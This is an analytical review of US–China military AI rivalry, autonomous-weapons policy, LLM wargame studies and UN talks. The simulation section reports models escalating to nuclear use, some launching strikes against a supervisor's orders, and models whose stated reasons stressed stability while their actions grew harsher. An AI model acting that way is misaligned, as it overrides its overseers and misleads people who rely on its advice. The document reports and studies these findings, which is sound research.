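Since 2025, American policy has put more emphasis on speed. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 mostly concerns companies, data centres and exports, but it also says the United States must "aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces" to stay the leading military power, while keeping that AI secure and reliable.

The Pentagon's AI strategy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026, goes further. It calls for an "AI-first" force and for the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. One of its seven lead projects is developing AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. The strategy says that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend. The Pentagon has thus adopted as policy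 the trade of safety for speed that Armstrong and colleagues modelled.

Trump's June 2026 memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), says that bureaucracy slowed American forces while competitors used AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". It promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. It also gave Hegseth until early September 2026 to update Directive 3000.09 and required him to review it every year after that.

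The memorandum does not tell Hegseth to drop the standard of human judgement. It requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and to operate within the law. But it rescinds President Joe Biden's October 2024 memorandum and the accompanying guidance, which listed forbidden uses of AI, including removing humans from a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The new memorandum contains no such list. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the civil liberties group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's assurances about constitutional rights as lip service.

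The memorandum is some of the best documentary evidence that rivalry puts pressure on limits, because in it a president cited competitors' behaviour and reopened the main American rule on autonomous weapons. The idea is older than the memorandum. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that some senior defence leaders think the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, which is the logic of the security dilemma.

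Some members of Congress responded by trying to make the limits firmer. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require that operators be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and that the weapons keep records of how they selected targets. It would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Most of these provisions came from a Democratic bill, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them.

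If Congress passed these provisions, no defense secretary could repeal them alone. In the same draft, the senators urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous weapons, so they evidently saw no contradiction between arming quickly and legislating. They kept "appropriate levels of human judgment" as the basic standard but added practical requirements that make it more specific.

*Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, argues that the United States should extend its lead in AI as far as possible while holding to its standard of human judgement, because a near-equal balance with an uncooperative China would start a race to the bottom in norms. It rates the potential for the two countries to cooperate on the norms of war as low. But a lead does not necessarily make a country feel secure enough to slow down. The United States was already ahead when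 Hegseth and Trump told the armed forces to move faster, and both cited competition as a reason.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's 2025 contract with the Pentagon came with the company's own limits on how the armed forces could use its models. The January 2026 strategy required officials to add permission for "any lawful use" to AI contracts within 180 days, which would stop suppliers from setting limits stricter than the law. Anthropic accepted most military uses but insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued in February that current models were not reliable enough to power such weapons, though he thought the weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. Pentagon officials replied that they did not want to do either of these things, but would not let a company decide which lawful uses were acceptable.

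Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February. Anthropic did not give way, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, with up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage American systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work and said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force.

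Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation.

In June Trump's memorandum made the Pentagon's position general policy. Contracts must now ensure that no company can switch off, weaken or materially alter a military AI system without the government's approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* directly links this clause to the feud with Anthropic. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* describes this as a threat to AI companies that limit what the government may do with their products.

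The dispute removed a private limit that was stricter than American law. The law of war and Directive 3000.09 applied to the armed forces both before and after the dispute. The directive does not define a "fully autonomous" weapon, so the two sides were arguing about a category that American policy does not contain. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

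It is also hard to say how much rivalry with China shaped the memorandum. The text mentions competitors, but it also includes objections to dependence on single vendors and a defense of the chain of command. A government with no rival might also refuse to let a contractor veto its operations.

### China's plans and military-civil fusion

China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of 2017 is mainly an economic programme, with targets that include a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030. A shorter part on military-civil fusion calls for AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment, and for research to flow more easily between civilian institutes and the armed forces. Military use was therefore an official aim of Chinese AI policy at about the time the Pentagon set up Project Maven, and five years before the American chip controls.

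Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy in the mid-2010s and has headed a commission on it since 2017. American officials often cite it as proof that no Chinese AI company is purely civilian. In his 2026 memorandum, Trump similarly tells the armed forces to adapt commercial technology and form "deep, proactive partnerships with industry". The two systems differ more in how freely a company can refuse the military. Anthropic turned down a military demand and took the government to court. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and a Chinese company that publicly defied the army would take a much greater risk.

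China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, three days after the American AI Action Plan. The Chinese plan has a very different tone and presents AI as a global public good. It proposes common safety standards, help for developing countries with digital infrastructure, and more energy-efficient AI. It is a diplomatic text for foreign governments, so it shows how Beijing wants others to see its AI policy but reveals little about the PLA.

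### Intelligentised warfare

Chinese military theorists describe a progression from mechanised war, which depends on engines and armour, to "informatised" war, which depends on networks and data, and then to intelligentised war. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". Xi called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities" in his report to the 2022 Communist Party congress. Both documents give broad instructions to modernise, and neither specifies how much control a human must keep over a weapon.

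Chinese officers have been more specific in articles and books. Some have predicted a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat becomes too fast for human minds to follow and commanders have to hand more decisions to machines. Elsa Kania, an American researcher, brought this idea to Western attention in 2017, so some Chinese officers expected pressure to remove humans from decisions well before the present excitement about AGI. But these officers were making arguments that their superiors may reject. Foreign analysts also tend to translate the most striking passages, and other Chinese writers insist that humans must stay in command.

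The Pentagon's 2022 report on Chinese military power describes a newer concept, "multi-domain precision warfare", in which the PLA would use big data and AI to find weak points in the American military's network of sensors, commanders and weapons, and strike them. The concept is plainly a response to American forces. It requires data analysis and fast targeting, which narrow AI can provide.

### The United States as model and threat

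The political scientist Jinghan Zeng argues in a 2025 article that Chinese strategists treat the United States both as a benchmark and as a source of anxiety, according to a summary in *General Artificial Intelligence and the US–PRC Arms Race* (Khalymon and Tyshchuk, 2026). When American forces adopt a new use of AI, Chinese strategists examine their own weaknesses, imitate the Americans and press for faster plans. Zeng warns that this could lead to hasty use of unsafe systems.

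This is closer to evidence of an arms race than parallel budgets are, because it shows one side responding to the other. But it covers what strategists think, not what the PLA then bought. Imitation could also help restrain both sides, since Chinese forces might copy American standards of reliability and ethics along with American weapons. If so, a looser Directive 3000.09 could weaken standards in China too.

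Yi Ding and Tianjiao Jiang, also writing in 2025, focus on nuclear weapons. According to Khalymon and Tyshchuk, Ding and Jiang warn that military AI, especially in nuclear-related roles, could lead to accidental escalation or the premature use of nuclear weapons. Opaque systems that are hard to control would add to the danger and might set off a new arms race. Ding and Jiang recommend that China strengthen its own intelligent technologies and promote international rules for military AI.

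The first recommendation would give American planners another reason to arm, even if it were meant only for defense. The second suggests that strategists can fear the rival without turning against law. American senators similarly endorsed both autonomous weapons and a ban on letting AI make nuclear launch decisions in the same bill.

### Whether AGI appears in the texts

AGI is almost absent from the military texts. Directive 3000.09 does not mention it. The 2026 memorandum refers to "frontier models", the most advanced general-purpose models available, and takes its definition of AI from existing law. Its deadlines are for procurement, computing, testing and training, not the arrival of AGI. The 2025 Action Plan is openly about winning a race but sets no target for AGI.

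Chinese military texts are mainly about uncrewed systems, command and data. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The Politburo was meeting on the economy and also mentioned preventing risks, so the statement is weak evidence of a military programme.

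In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay is some evidence that Chinese leaders have heard of superintelligence and take it seriously. It does not show that they want to build it first, since a government that fears losing control has reason to slow down as well as to stay ahead.

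The doctrines therefore only partly support the second claim. Both governments want AI throughout their armed forces, and each cites or studies the other. But they began working toward this before AGI became a political goal, and neither country's published doctrine depends on building AGI.

### Khalymon and Tyshchuk's "legal vacuum"

Khalymon and Tyshchuk, two legal scholars at Ukraine's border guard academy, go further and make all three claims in a peer-reviewed article. They conclude that the United States and China are in an arms race for AGI, that the race is transforming deterrence, and that international law has fallen so far behind that it leaves a "legal vacuum".

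The researchers compare official American and Chinese strategies, laws and directives, review public figures on defence AI spending, and use foresight, a way of reasoning about plausible futures. They conclude that AI shortens the time between observing an enemy and acting, which leaves people less time to intervene and makes unintended escalation more likely. They describe the American approach as a public-private partnership with formal human control, and the Chinese approach as centrally coordinated and built for rapid expansion.

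The comparison depends on a misreading of Directive 3000.09. Khalymon and Tyshchuk write that since 2012 it has required autonomous systems to "allow a human to make all key decisions on the use of force". The directive has no such requirement, and it includes a procedure for approving weapons that select and attack targets on their own. The error greatly exaggerates the contrast between a restrained United States and a permissive China. Khalymon and Tyshchuk also dismiss China's position paper on military AI as unenforceable because it provides no monitoring or sanctions. But no outside body enforces the directive either. It is an internal policy, and a deputy secretary can waive the review it requires.

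The paper's handling of Chinese sources is also unreliable. One passage calls the 2017 plan the "New General AI Plan", though the plan's title refers to a new generation of AI and the paper's own tables name it correctly. This error makes a plan for AI as a whole look like a plan for AGI. Another passage cites the Global AI Governance Action Plan as evidence that China is rapidly expanding military AI, though the literature review describes it as a plan for cooperation, safety standards and aid to developing countries. The paper doesn't analyse any PLA doctrine directly.

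The evidence for AGI is just as weak. The paper says AGI plays a central role in both countries' defence doctrines, but its source is an interview with a RAND researcher rather than a doctrine. Most of its examples are drones, robot swarms and targeting software, all of which exist without AGI. The paper also credits America's Third Offset Strategy with funding systems that have AGI components, but the Pentagon launched that strategy in 2014, and no such components existed.

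The spending review also does not test whether there is an arms race. The only sum the article cites is a Pentagon contract with the company Scale AI worth up to $100 million. The article does not give a series of budgets for either country or check whether one responded to the other. Khalymon and Tyshchuk summarise the objection by Schmid and colleagues that "innovation race" is a better description, but then use "arms race" without answering the objection.

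Their most useful argument is that export-control arrangements such as the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which states coordinate limits on sales of missile technology, cannot test how an AI system behaves or punish repeated violations. This is a weakness, but a law still applies when no one inspects compliance, so it does not establish a legal vacuum. Whether existing humanitarian law covers these weapons is a separate question about how its rules apply to their use. The proposals for common testing standards and defined levels of autonomy would be worth considering even without a race for AGI.

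### Written policy and military practice

Khalymon and Tyshchuk acknowledge that they relied on public material and that secret programmes may look different. The same limit applies to every comparison of doctrines. Trump's June memorandum called for a classified annex within 90 days, so the public American policy is incomplete. China has not published a rule like Directive 3000.09, which may mean that it has none or that the PLA keeps its rules secret.

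The Senate draft would give the Pentagon's operational testing office the job of checking that autonomous weapons work against an enemy who adapts. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. This cut could weaken testing even as the legal standard becomes stricter.

Armed forces may also adopt AI faster than they update their policies. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that American forces had already used AI-powered systems in large operations in Venezuela and Iran when officials began updating the directive. Much of that AI helped people to analyse information and choose targets, a use that the directive barely covers. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no comparable evidence of how its officers would use intelligentised weapons or how much control they would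 keep over them in combat.

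## War games, simulations and opinion surveys

Budgets and doctrines show what governments have done, but not what they would have done without a rival. Experiments can come closer to showing this, because a researcher can change one fact, such as whether a rival is building a certain weapon, and keep the rest the same. But AI models, students or other volunteers stand in for governments, usually in invented crises. Most experiments test how conflicts escalate or what makes people support a weapon, and AGI appears mainly in exercises with human players.

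### Nuclear crises between AI models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. The two invented countries loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has better technology and far more warheads, while the other has a larger army and a leader who likes taking risks.

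In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The software sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one and revealed the accident only to the side that had made the move.

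The models played 21 games. In 95% of them, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind intended for the battlefield, and in 76% at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. Three actions reached the level of all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose one deliberately, and accidents escalated the other two from less severe actions chosen by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Nuclear threats were also ineffective, with opponents de-escalating after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

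GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it lost all four matches against the other models and seldom used nuclear weapons. When the scenario set a time limit, it won six of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. A deadline puts a losing player in much the same position as a state that expects its rival to reach AGI soon and stay ahead for good, so this result fits the theory of preventive war. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, such as a regime fighting for survival, and Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

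The rules also rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side with the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. A player that conceded while its opponent stood firm would lose territory, and no rule counted a peaceful settlement as a win. Some players were also told that an opportunity "may not come again". The 95% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often governments, or even these models under other rules, would use nuclear weapons.

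The differences between models are more informative, because all three played by the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a crisis over an alliance, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated quickly to threats of strategic attack. A government that consulted such a model could get very different advice depending on which company supplied the model.

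### What earlier and newer models did

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran a forerunner of this experiment with five older models. In each run, copies of one model played eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers ran each model ten times from each of three starting scenarios: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack.

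Military strength rose with every model and in every starting scenario, even though the nations could also disarm. Rivera and colleagues call this a sign of arms-race dynamics. This result is the closest these simulations come to testing whether rivals militarise in response to each other, but rising totals alone cannot show that they do. In Richardson's equation, a nation's arms can also grow for reasons unrelated to its rival's arms. Some of the simulated nations had conflicting goals from the start and may have armed to pursue them.

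The models' written reasoning gives some evidence that they respond to a rival's new weapons. In one run, GPT-3.5, playing a nation called Red, described its neighbour Purple's new nuclear weapons as a threat, then increased its own forces and launched a full nuclear attack on Purple. This follows the logic of preventive war, but it is one striking example, and a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its actions.

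Nuclear strikes were rare in these games. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one, and GPT-3.5 did so in about 0.2% of its actions. The exception was GPT-4-Base, which was not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm and chose nuclear strikes about 7% of the time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 later models with similar results. Some launched nuclear strikes in violation of a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not remove the danger.

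Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, showed that simple changes can make a model much less aggressive. They reran the war game with the calm opening, using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. When they told it to think about ways to de-escalate before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57% and it stopped launching nuclear strikes. Making its answers less random cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature.

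That conclusion goes further than a test of one small model can support. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the calmer nations still achieved their goals, and GPT-5.2's restraint in Payne's open-ended games made it easy to exploit. Instructions can also increase escalation. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a simulation of a dispute over Greenland, all eight models escalated more after the researchers primed them to use coercion.

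The largest test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), put 151 expert-written scenarios involving real countries to eight American and Chinese models and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In a crisis, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers but threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

| Study | Set-up | Use of nuclear weapons |
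|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Eight invented nations, 14 days | At most 0.2% of actions, or about 7% for GPT-4-Base |
| Payne | Two invented nuclear powers, up to 40 turns | Tactical use in 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Real countries, one question at a time | Under 2% of answers |

These figures are closer than they look, because Payne counted whole games while the other two studies counted single decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two decisions per turn. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of being to use nuclear weapons, about 47% of games would include nuclear use. A small risk in each decision can therefore become a large one over a long crisis. Differences in the rules and the choice of models probably explain much of the remaining gap.

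The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis prompts. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. They chose these options slightly less often for China than for Britain. Some of this variation may reflect real policy, since a quarter of the sampled answers on China mentioned the country's promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

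Chinese models differ too much from one another to stand in for the Chinese government. In these tests, GLM and DeepSeek chose nuclear options most often, while ERNIE, also Chinese, chose them least. However, *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* found systematic differences between Chinese and Western models, so where a developer is based may matter in some settings. The language of the prompt can also change the advice. Jensen and colleagues cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

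On the same benchmark, GLM refused to cooperate with agreements limiting nuclear weapons in 72% of answers, while ERNIE cooperated in 59%. But these questions allowed only a yes or a no. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions. Real negotiators also bargain over conditions, so the original refusal rates probably exaggerate the models' opposition to agreements.

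AI players do not always escalate to war. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put two nuclear-armed AI players into a border crisis. The players staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, which surprised the researchers. As the title suggests, nobody yet knows how much of the escalation in such games comes from the models and how much from the game's design.

### Experts and models in the same US–China crisis

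Researchers can check AI players by giving people the same crisis. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues did this in *Human vs. Machine* (2024) with 214 people from the armed forces, intelligence agencies, government and universities, divided into 48 teams. The teams advised the US president in a fictional 2026 crisis in which small vessels of China's maritime militia confronted an American aircraft carrier group near Taiwan.

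The teams first recommended how the carrier group should respond and whether it should use a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew was trained. In the second round, whatever the teams had advised, the president had used the weapon and it had misfired, killing or injuring Chinese militia members. Each team then had to respond to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep things as they were.

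China's attitude changed what the experts recommended, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training made no detectable difference. The first finding supports the idea that people react strongly to a rival's apparent intentions. The second is worrying for anyone who hopes that officers will use AI weapons only when they work well. But each comparison had only about 24 teams on each side, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

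Three OpenAI models then played the same game, each simulating whole teams of experts. GPT-3.5 matched the experts' choices on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models were less like the experts. All three chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose to use the AI weapon more often, though only to help with targeting. Among the teams that had started with de-escalation, 65% of the expert teams turned aggressive after the misfire, compared with 73% to 86% of the simulated teams. The margins of error are wide, and the experts' range overlaps with GPT-4's.

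The models were worst at imitating disagreement. Simulated team members rarely argued, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing every member as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's choices. Models that cannot represent such differences are a poor substitute for a government in which cautious and aggressive officials argue.

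Newer models do not clearly avoid this problem. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them with students in four simulations, including one about the United States, China and Taiwan. Depending on the model, the models chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of cases in the first round, and in only 16% to 33% in the second. The models' actions also became harsher between rounds, while their explanations still stressed stability and cooperation. An officer who read only the explanation could therefore miss how aggressive the advice was.

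The experts in the Taiwan game all advised the American side, and the researchers wrote China's moves in advance. The experiment can therefore show how people with a mostly American outlook react to China, but not whether Chinese officials would react the same way, as they would have to for an arms race to occur.

### People playing governments near AGI

RAND has run the most extensive games about AGI itself. Girven, who works on them, reports 52 runs of nine scenarios with policymakers, researchers, technologists and company leaders. Each run lasts two hours. The players act as the senior officials on the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, which advises the president, and recommend how the government should respond to an AI crisis.

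*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on what they understood AGI to be. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

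This fits Mueller's argument that beliefs about AGI matter more than what it can actually do. But nobody assigned the players their beliefs at random. People who already favoured a tough policy towards China may have been readier to believe in a first-mover advantage, in which case the belief didn't cause the recommendation. Researchers could test this by giving otherwise identical groups different intelligence reports about how long a lead in AGI would last.

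*Intelligence Rising*, another game, has teams play governments and AI companies. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told them that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The team's choice shows that informed people may try to slow a rival even at the risk of a wider conflict. The moderator judged the effect on the chance of invasion, so the session isn't evidence that export controls would make one more likely.

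A count of how often players in these games raced, attacked or bargained would be weak evidence of how governments would behave. RAND has run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, or about six times each on average. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), for example, covers four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. If all four groups made the same choice, that could easily be chance, since a fair coin lands heads four times in a row once in 16 tries. The players are also volunteers who know that nobody will die, and they have two hours for a decision that a government might debate for weeks.

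Governments and think tanks mostly use war games to find gaps in plans. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) recommends an exercise on what might lead Washington to block a Chinese AGI programme and how it would do so. Such an exercise could reveal that officials have no agreed threshold for acting, or that they would misread a Chinese warning, but it couldn't show how likely an American attack is.

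### What people think when a rival has the weapon

Survey experiments test most directly whether a rival's weapons increase support for one's own. In an early experiment on autonomous weapons, published in 2016, the American political scientist Michael Horowitz randomly assigned American respondents different descriptions of the weapons, so that any difference between the groups' answers could be attributed to the descriptions. Support for developing autonomous weapons was higher among respondents who read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Respondents were also more willing to use the weapons if this would protect American troops.

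Horowitz's survey is good evidence that a rival's weapon can cause people to support a similar one, which budget figures cannot show. But he asked about an imagined situation, and about weapons rather than AGI. His respondents were members of the public, who do not decide what the Pentagon buys. The result matters for law because campaigners cite public opposition as a reason to ban autonomous weapons, and that reason is weaker if the opposition declines as soon as a rival builds them.

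Rivalry is only one influence on public opinion. In a later experiment, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka found that Americans' views of autonomous weapons depended heavily on whether they thought the weapons made more mistakes than human-operated ones. Sarah Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace tested arguments about American drone strikes and found that telling people the strikes broke international law reduced support. They studied an existing weapon with a human operator, so the effect might be weaker or stronger for an autonomous one.

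If a race weakens the law, legal objections should carry less weight once a rival has the weapon. Testing this would take four groups of respondents, varying whether they are told that China has the weapon and whether they are told that it is illegal. Suppose, with invented figures, that learning the weapon is illegal lowers support from 50% to 35% when no rival has it, but only from 60% to 57% when China does. The law's effect would then have shrunk from 15 points to 3. If it had stayed at 15, rivalry would have raised support without weakening respect for the law.

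Payne cites a 2025 survey experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz, which suggests that nuclear threats backed by automated systems can be more credible because humans have less control over them. If leaders agree, they have a reason to automate besides speed and accuracy.

Surveys without an experiment can measure people's fears but can't identify their causes. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters about 18 risks, including an AI arms race and war between great powers. Voters generally rated the risks as more likely and more harmful than the experts did. The experts had all published at leading machine-learning conferences but were not necessarily experts on war, and only 1.5% of the 8,000 invited agreed to take part.

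The voters were also more likely than the experts to want slower AI development. More than half of each group wanted international treaties and organisations, rather than companies or national governments, to manage the risks. These answers show little public demand for a race, but the question about pace did not mention China, and Horowitz's results suggest that some voters might have answered differently if it had.

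## Votes and negotiations on autonomous weapons and military AI

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 but still have no treaty on them. The record of those talks shows which states resisted new rules, when, and with what arguments, so it can be used to test the claim that the US–China race weakens the law on weapons. If the race caused this resistance, American and Chinese positions should have hardened as the race intensified. Resistance that began earlier, or came mainly from other countries, would need another explanation.

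### From the first meetings to the September 2026 report

The parties to the CCW agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, then created the GGE at a review conference, which they hold about every five years to set the CCW's course. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles, which are non-binding and contain no prohibitions. The principles affirm that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them.

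Many states wanted to start treaty talks at the next review conference, in December 2021. The United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead, Russia and India also opposed a treaty, and the discussions continued. In 2023 the parties all agreed to have the GGE "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature (United Nations, 2025). Diplomats use "instrument" for any agreed text, from a treaty to a code of conduct, so the parties could work on the content while disagreeing about whether it would bind them.

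The GGE met formally on autonomous weapons for 30 days over three years, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. In a Reuters interview that Al-Monitor (2026) carried in March, he said he feared that "we will be overtaken by technological developments". On the last day, 4 September, American and Russian opposition still made diplomats doubt that there would be an agreement, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. The delegates stopped the clock, a diplomatic fiction that keeps the official date from changing, and adopted the report early the next morning.

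The report gives the first description of lethal autonomous weapons that all 128 parties have accepted. It covers weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, and excludes attacks in which people decide the specific targets and the timing. According to a United Nations transcript of the final day, In den Bosch interpreted the description as applying to what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Under this interpretation, a formation that a commander has picked out counts as a specific group of targets, but a class of objects from which the weapon itself chooses does not. Directive 3000.09 makes much the same distinction, which may help explain why the American delegation praised the result.

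The rest of the report is mostly precautions. States should keep the weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, area and operating time, and be able to stop them where feasible. They should also guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. This summary follows 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the UN documents.

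Austria said at a preparatory meeting the following week that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Türkiye accepted the report only on the understanding that "must" refers to duties each state already has, and that the text does not express settled custom. Türkiye, like the United States, has not joined Additional Protocol I. Its statement would make it harder to argue later that the report had helped create a customary rule binding on Türkiye.

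### The treaty the Red Cross wants

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed the best-known outline of a treaty. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed the group's draft as a fair summary of where states agreed, but pointed out that they had agreed on general principles of existing law and not on any new prohibition.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot predict well enough, and those designed or used to target people directly. ICRC (2026) proposes restricting the remaining autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", meaning objects such as tanks and warships that are military regardless of how they are being used. A house becomes a military objective only through its use, location or purpose, which a machine would have to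 infer from the circumstances.

Under these rules, an army could send a drone to look for a certain model of tank, if the drone met the other limits. The army could not use a drone that attacked anyone carrying a rifle, even on a battlefield with no civilians, because a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender may look like one who is fighting. A border gun that fired by itself at anyone who approached would also be illegal. States that see military value in such weapons would therefore have to make a concession, which the 2019 principles did not require.

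The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* describes an arms race in new military technology that is speeding up the spread of autonomous weapons. But it refers to armed conflicts across the world, and its argument does not depend on AGI or the US–China rivalry.

### Rival plans for the Review Conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and the parties had to decide what the GGE would do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, circulated a slower plan on 23 October (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States submitted its own paper on 4 November.

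| Plan | Kind of text | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Peru's draft mandate | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Decision of 21 November | "Instrument", legal status undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The American paper, as 日本時事新聞 summarises it, argued that states can revise a non-binding text more easily as technology and military practice change, and can apply it without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. The paper added that autonomy, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

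The argument from speed fits poorly with the American timetable. The United States wanted five years for a text that states could apply immediately, while Peru proposed to draft a treaty in two years. The treaty would still have needed ratification, so it might not have taken effect much sooner, but the longer timetable suggests that the United States was in no hurry for either kind of text.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

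Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes this as a dispute over observers' rights. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) says the main question was whether and when the European Union could speak. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and it could not formally review how the convention was working. Diplomats bargained over autonomous weapons in closed meetings instead.

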